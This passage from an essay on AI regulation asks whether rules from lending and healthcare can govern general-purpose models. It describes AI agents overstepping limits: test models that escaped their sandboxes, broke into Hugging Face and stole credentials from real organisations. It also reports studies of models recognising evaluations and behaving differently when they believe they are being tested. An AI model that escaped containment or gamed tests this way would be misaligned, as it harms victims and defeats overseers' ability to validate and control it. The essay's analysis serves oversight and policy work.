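The new legal problems include copyright, defamation, fraud with cloned voices and help with biological weapons. Each has its own laws, experts and attitude to risk. Copyright disputes mostly reach a court after the copying has happened, whereas governments try to prevent biological weapons from being made. Experience with loans and insurance claims is little help with either, however well the lending rules work.

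Responsibility is hard to assign partly because courts usually hold a company liable only for harm it could have foreseen. Telephone makers, for example, aren't liable for crimes that people plan by telephone. American product law also has a rule for suppliers of parts. A supplier is liable if the part itself is defective, if building it into the product makes it defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in building it in. This rule works when an investigator can still tell the part from the product, as with a brake in a car, but fine-tuning changes the part itself. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that developers should escape responsibility, because developers are few and keep control of the systems they release.

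Their main recommendation is to regulate uses and consequences. That supports transfer where a bank or hospital uses a general model for a job the law already covers, and limits it where the rule would apply to the developer. They accept regulation by technical properties only if three conditions hold:

- Rules about uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical for the risk. In nuclear power, for example, the damage from a meltdown is too severe for a regulator to wait for it.
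- The harm is severe and plausible, and the technology itself is responsible for it. Image generators can produce fake sexual pictures of real people cheaply and in huge numbers, so a law might require a filter inside the generator.
- The benefits of the technical rule outweigh its costs. Supporters of bans on facial recognition make this argument, and some American state and local governments have adopted such bans.

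A language model that scores loans fails the first condition because lending law can already deal with it. One that helps with biological weapons probably meets that condition, but people disagree about how plausible the danger is and how much useful research a strict rule would slow down.

Regulators can regulate the company that develops a model, as well as the model's uses or technical properties. They can require the company to keep records, admit independent reviewers and report incidents, whatever the model's purpose or size. The charge of shallowness therefore applies much more strongly to rules that treat a technical number as a measure of danger than to rules about how a developer behaves.

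### Harm before anybody uses the model

Regulating how a model is used works best if the model does little harm before anyone puts it to use. But in 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems while their developers were still testing them.

*An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (Gold, 2026) describes the best-known case. OpenAI was measuring how well its new models could hack, with their usual restrictions switched off, inside a sealed test environment. The models used a previously unknown security flaw to get out, eventually reached the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI's first explanation was that a model had expected to find the answers to the test there. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before learning that OpenAI was responsible.

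Anthropic then audited 141,006 of its own cybersecurity tests and found that an error had left some of them connected to the internet, according to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. In a few cases, Claude had attacked real organisations, mistaking them for part of the exercise. It took credentials and a database from one, and used malicious software to steal credentials from another. Some of these breaches happened in April, but Anthropic did not discover them until July.

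Even the audit was incomplete, because the AI agent that Anthropic relied on to search the records missed a fourth incident, from January, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Staff found it in August while preparing records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Many of these may turn out to be minor. OpenAI told ITPro that it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack.

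A credit model cannot refuse anybody a loan while it is being tested, because the bank ignores its output. Testing an agent means letting it act, and a test of its most dangerous abilities is more informative with its restrictions off. The finance and healthcare practice of testing before use can therefore cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Lending law and medical device review would not have applied to any of these agent tests, since no lender or hospital was involved.

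Sampling would also have been a poor way to find the incidents. If each of the three that Anthropic first disclosed appeared in only one of the 141,006 records, a reviewer who read 400 records at random would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of them. A 95 per cent chance would have required reading about 89,000. A simple program that listed every connection to the outside world would probably have done better.

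One reply is that the law already covers testing. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that an ordinary security company that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and perhaps regulatory action. The victim of a break-in has much the same complaint whether the software responsible was on sale or still being tested. But victims need to know who was responsible before they can sue, and Hugging Face did not at first know who had broken in.

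Sector regulators also have experience with dangerous tests. The FDA controls when a company may first try a new drug on people. Knight Capital mixed up disaster-drill data with live trading, a failure of separation similar to Anthropic's. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for accidents in which small faults combine in ways nobody planned for. Engineers have studied such accidents for decades, which is reassuring, but Perrow thought that some complicated systems would keep having them despite extra safeguards.

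The main change is that the models are more capable. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing was "totally normal" but that models had become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems. A regulator could require developers to have an outsider check the sandbox before a dangerous test, to log every connection, to put somebody in charge of stopping the test, and to report escapes by a deadline. The reporting rule would need a shared definition of an escape, and OpenAI told ITPro that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises in which participants worked through an imagined loss of control at an AI laboratory in 2025. The institute concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the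 models could do.

So rules about use are not enough for developers that test powerful agents. The incidents are much weaker evidence against hard limits, outside review and incident reports, all of which a developer can apply before release.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A scorecard gives an application the same points whether the applicant is real or invented by an examiner. A language model may pick up clues that somebody is testing it and behave differently. That would undermine the fourth of the five conditions, that a system behaves in use as it did in tests.

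In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell evaluations from ordinary use. They collected 413 records of evaluations and 333 of ordinary use, including chats and coding sessions, and asked 12 models questions such as whether each exchange served a practical task or measured the model's performance. Their main result is each model's AUC, the measure that Michigan's researchers used for sepsis. Here it is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

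These scores show what models can do when asked directly, which is probably more than they do unprompted. The scores also depend on the method, since using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some of them by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues had to assume that the models answered honestly.

Models sometimes mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, either in a single message or while they controlled a simulated robot step by step. Where their reasoning was visible, it suggested that they suspected a test in 19 per cent of the single-message cases and 6 per cent of the robot cases. Most of these suspicions came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Training can change the rate considerably. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per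 cent later. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed it, because written reasoning often leaves out what influenced an answer.

Recognising a test is a problem for validation only if it changes what the model does. *SayDo* found that DeepSeek's model acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the cases in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of those in which it did not. But the suspicious cases may have differed in other ways, and the researchers saw no systematic effect on outcomes. In one case, suspicion may even have encouraged the hazardous act. The model thought it might be correct to refuse to pour a liquid, then reasoned that the testers probably wanted it poured, and poured it. Experiments that change the model's suspicion directly provide better evidence. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.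 A model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, recommends that people making safety claims state whether they measured recognition of a test or a change in behaviour.

The damage to validation is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests. It acts harmfully at a rate *a* when it recognises a test and *b* when it does not. The testers will measure

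*m* = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, misbehaves 5 per cent of the time otherwise, and recognises 90 per cent of its tests. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.5 per cent. In real use, where the model seldom suspects a test, the rate will be close to 5 per cent, about ten times higher. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

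A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation, and may then take risks it would otherwise avoid. Claude's mistake about which organisations belonged to the exercise led to attacks with real victims. Training a model to spot tests more accurately might have prevented those attacks, but it would also make the model's good behaviour in tests less informative.

A bank can answer this objection by running a language model on today's real applications without acting on the output until it has compared it with its staff's decisions. Because the cases are real, they contain no clue that the model is being tested. The FDA's proposed competency assessment includes a similar step for medical devices. Developers can similarly build tests from real conversations by removing a model's last reply and having a new model write it. This method is imperfect. When Li and colleagues replaced up to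 nine of the last messages, the models' ratings still depended on which company's model had produced the original conversation.

Testers have no supply of real cases for the gravest dangers. They can't wait for a terrorist's request to try on the model, so they have to stage one, and a capable model may detect that it is staged. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's internal calculations, but outsiders can't do so when the developer keeps the model private. Evaluators who work inside the company could have that access. A spending limit or a blocked connection avoids the problem because it works whether or not the model detects a test.

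### Learning without small failures

Sector regulators learned mostly from failures that people survived and could then correct. Optum's customers could ask for a different label, and the exchanges added circuit breakers after the flash crash. A pandemic started with the help of an AI system might leave no chance for correction. Wang and colleagues, like Carpenter, point out that there is little or no historical data for estimating the probability of such a catastrophe.

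Waiting would not supply the missing data. If the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through ten years without one is 90 per cent, and if it is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is 99 per cent. Ten years without a disaster would therefore barely help a regulator tell which estimate is right.

The speed at which general-purpose models are replaced makes this problem worse. Michigan researchers published their check of Epic's sepsis model three years after its release, when many hospitals were still using it. But the three chatbots that Bean and colleagues studied were out of date by the time the study appeared. If regulators take as long to evaluate a chatbot as the sepsis check took, their findings may be sound but apply to a model that nobody uses any more.

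One reply is that a disaster usually takes several steps, and the early steps happen often enough to be counted. Engineers use the rates of such steps to estimate the risk of rare accidents. Suppose agents escape from their test environments 20 times a year, one escape in ten reaches another organisation, and one in a hundred of those does grave damage. That gives 20 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.02 grave accidents a year, or one every 50 years, even though nobody has yet seen one. The 2026 incidents, whose disclosed damage was limited, could provide the number of escapes and the share that reach another organisation if companies reported them in a standard form.

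The third number would still be largely a guess, and all three can change with the next model. Multiplying them also assumes that the fractions from past escapes apply to future ones. An agent skilled enough to escape a well-built sandbox is probably also better than average at the later steps, so the real risk may be higher than the calculated risk. Data on escapes also don't measure other dangers, such as a person using an obedient model to design a weapon.

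For weapons, Wang and colleagues suggest studying the "risk chain", the series of steps between a harmful intention and the harm. Somebody who wants to release a pathogen needs knowledge, biological materials, a laboratory, time and money. Governments already screen some sales of materials and license some laboratories, and they have experience of how well those controls work. Regulators can therefore identify which controls AI might weaken and strengthen the ones that remain. AI might, for example, combine several difficult steps into one or suggest a substitute for a restricted material. It directly threatens rules that rely on keeping knowledge scarce, but rules that rely on controlling physical materials may remain more effective. This approach draws more on biosecurity than on finance or healthcare, which suggests that sector experience is useful for catastrophic risk only if regulators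 choose the right sector.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for more continuity. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity and rejects the idea that it is about to become an uncontrollable superintelligence. By "normal" they do not mean harmless or predictable. In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter of the same name, they describe a long chain of causes between a more capable model and its effects on society. They believe that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that this gives institutions many chances to intervene.

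This is close to Wang and colleagues' advice to regulate uses, and it fits the sector cases well. A hospital decides whether to buy a system, which records the system can read and who checks its output, and a more capable model does not take those powers away. Batabyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the essay uses Epic's sepsis model to illustrate why adoption is slow where safety matters. That example only partly supports the argument. Many hospitals had adopted the model before outside researchers showed how many cases it missed, so institutions do not always use the leverage they have.

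Narayanan and Kapoor have debated Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI develops very rapidly. For Alexander, a crucial question is whether AI systems will soon be able to improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving itself. For example, a highly capable trading agent still needs a broker to accept its orders. They did not answer Alexander point by point because they thought the two sides' assumptions differed too much.

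The disagreement matters most where the external limit on an agent is a person's judgement. A broker's software will reject an order that is too large, however capable the agent becomes. But a clinician who has to approve an agent's denials restrains it only as long as she can tell a bad denial from a good one, which might become harder if the agent improves itself.

Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular because people would like it to be true, which may explain its readership but is not evidence that the essay is wrong. The 2026 incidents are a better test because they happened while companies were developing and evaluating models. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an agent connected to the internet already counts as deployed. This would preserve their claim, but deployment would then begin inside the developer's own offices, where banking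 and medical regulators have no authority.

They also write that controlling AI, even if its goals differ from ours, "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Anthropic's accidents give this some support, because the remedy was to disconnect the tests from the internet, which requires no scientific discovery. OpenAI's case supports it less, because its agents found a flaw that nobody had known about. Even an easy remedy gives no protection if a company fails to apply it, as when Knight failed to take the easy step of copying the new code to its eighth server.

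Even if AI is a normal technology like electricity, governments need not regulate only its uses. They set safety rules for power stations as well as for kettles. The comparison is therefore compatible with duties on the few companies that build the largest models, and someone who supports such duties can accept most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about deployment.

They advise building resilience, which means preparing institutions to adapt to unforeseen harms. They note that the effects of companion chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised when they wrote. This is a good argument for favouring monitoring and incident reports over long lists of predicted harms. Resilience is less reassuring against a harm so large that nobody gets a chance to adapt.

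### Whether the sector rules reduced harm

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in existing institutions depends on premise 2, that regulators found tools that work. Much of the evidence for this premise consists of penalties, recalls and lawsuits, which show only the failures that somebody caught. A regulator that punishes ten lenders may have found every offender or one in a hundred, and the harm a rule prevents produces no cases. Knight's collapse while the market access rule was in force does not prove the rule useless either, because nobody knows how many other firms it saved.

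Better evidence would compare similar people with and without the rule. The CFPB's removal of the effects test in July 2026 makes such a comparison possible, because some states have their own laws on disparate impact. Suppose that among borrowers with equal credit records, the gap in card approvals between white and Black applicants was 4 percentage points in each of two states before the change, and a year later was 5 points in the state with its own law and 7 in the other. The first state's increase suggests that something other than the rule change added about 1 point in both states. The remaining 2 points of the second state's increase are an estimate of what the federal rule had been preventing.

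The comparison would be difficult in practice. Many lenders use one model across the country, so lending might change in both states at once. Mortgage lenders record applicants' race, but the change should affect mortgages less because the Fair Housing Act still covers them. The effect should be larger for credit cards, but there researchers have to guess each applicant's race.

Some evidence suggests that legal duties help companies notice faults in AI agents. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. Staff could not match the actions in the agents' logs to the decisions they had led to. An outdated policy in the agents' reference documents also made them demand extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. Internal audit and everyday monitoring exposed these problems,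 but security testing had not. The agents also had far wider access than their tasks required, because the access system was designed for human employees with job descriptions.

The bank guidance on models excludes such agents, but the lender still had to be able to give accurate reasons for a refusal. Logs good enough for fixing software do not meet that standard, so the team had to build a record tying every action to a case. This suggests that an existing duty can improve a new kind of system. But Guda and colleagues describe their own project and have no comparison group. They report that the agents settled about four in five cases on the same day, which is a gain in speed but does not show that applicants got fairer decisions.

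Some rules need less statistical proof because a direct test can show whether they work. An examiner can send a broker's system an order above its limit and see whether the software blocks it. Confirming that a lender mailed an applicant a list of reasons proves much less, since the applicant may not have understood the letter or been able to act on it. Premise 2 is therefore better supported for hard limits than for explanations or human review, whose benefits depend on what people do next.

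A supporter of transfer can fairly reply that the alternatives have even less evidence behind them. No country has a long record of licensing AI models, and a new agency would start with no record. Weak evidence for the old rules is a reason to measure their effects when copying them. With hundreds of banks, a regulator could introduce an audit rule in stages, choose at random which banks go first, and compare their errors with those of the banks still waiting. The five or six developers of the largest models are too few for this, so the regulator could only compare incidents before and after the rule. A rule that makes companies report incidents will raise the count even if it makes the models safer.
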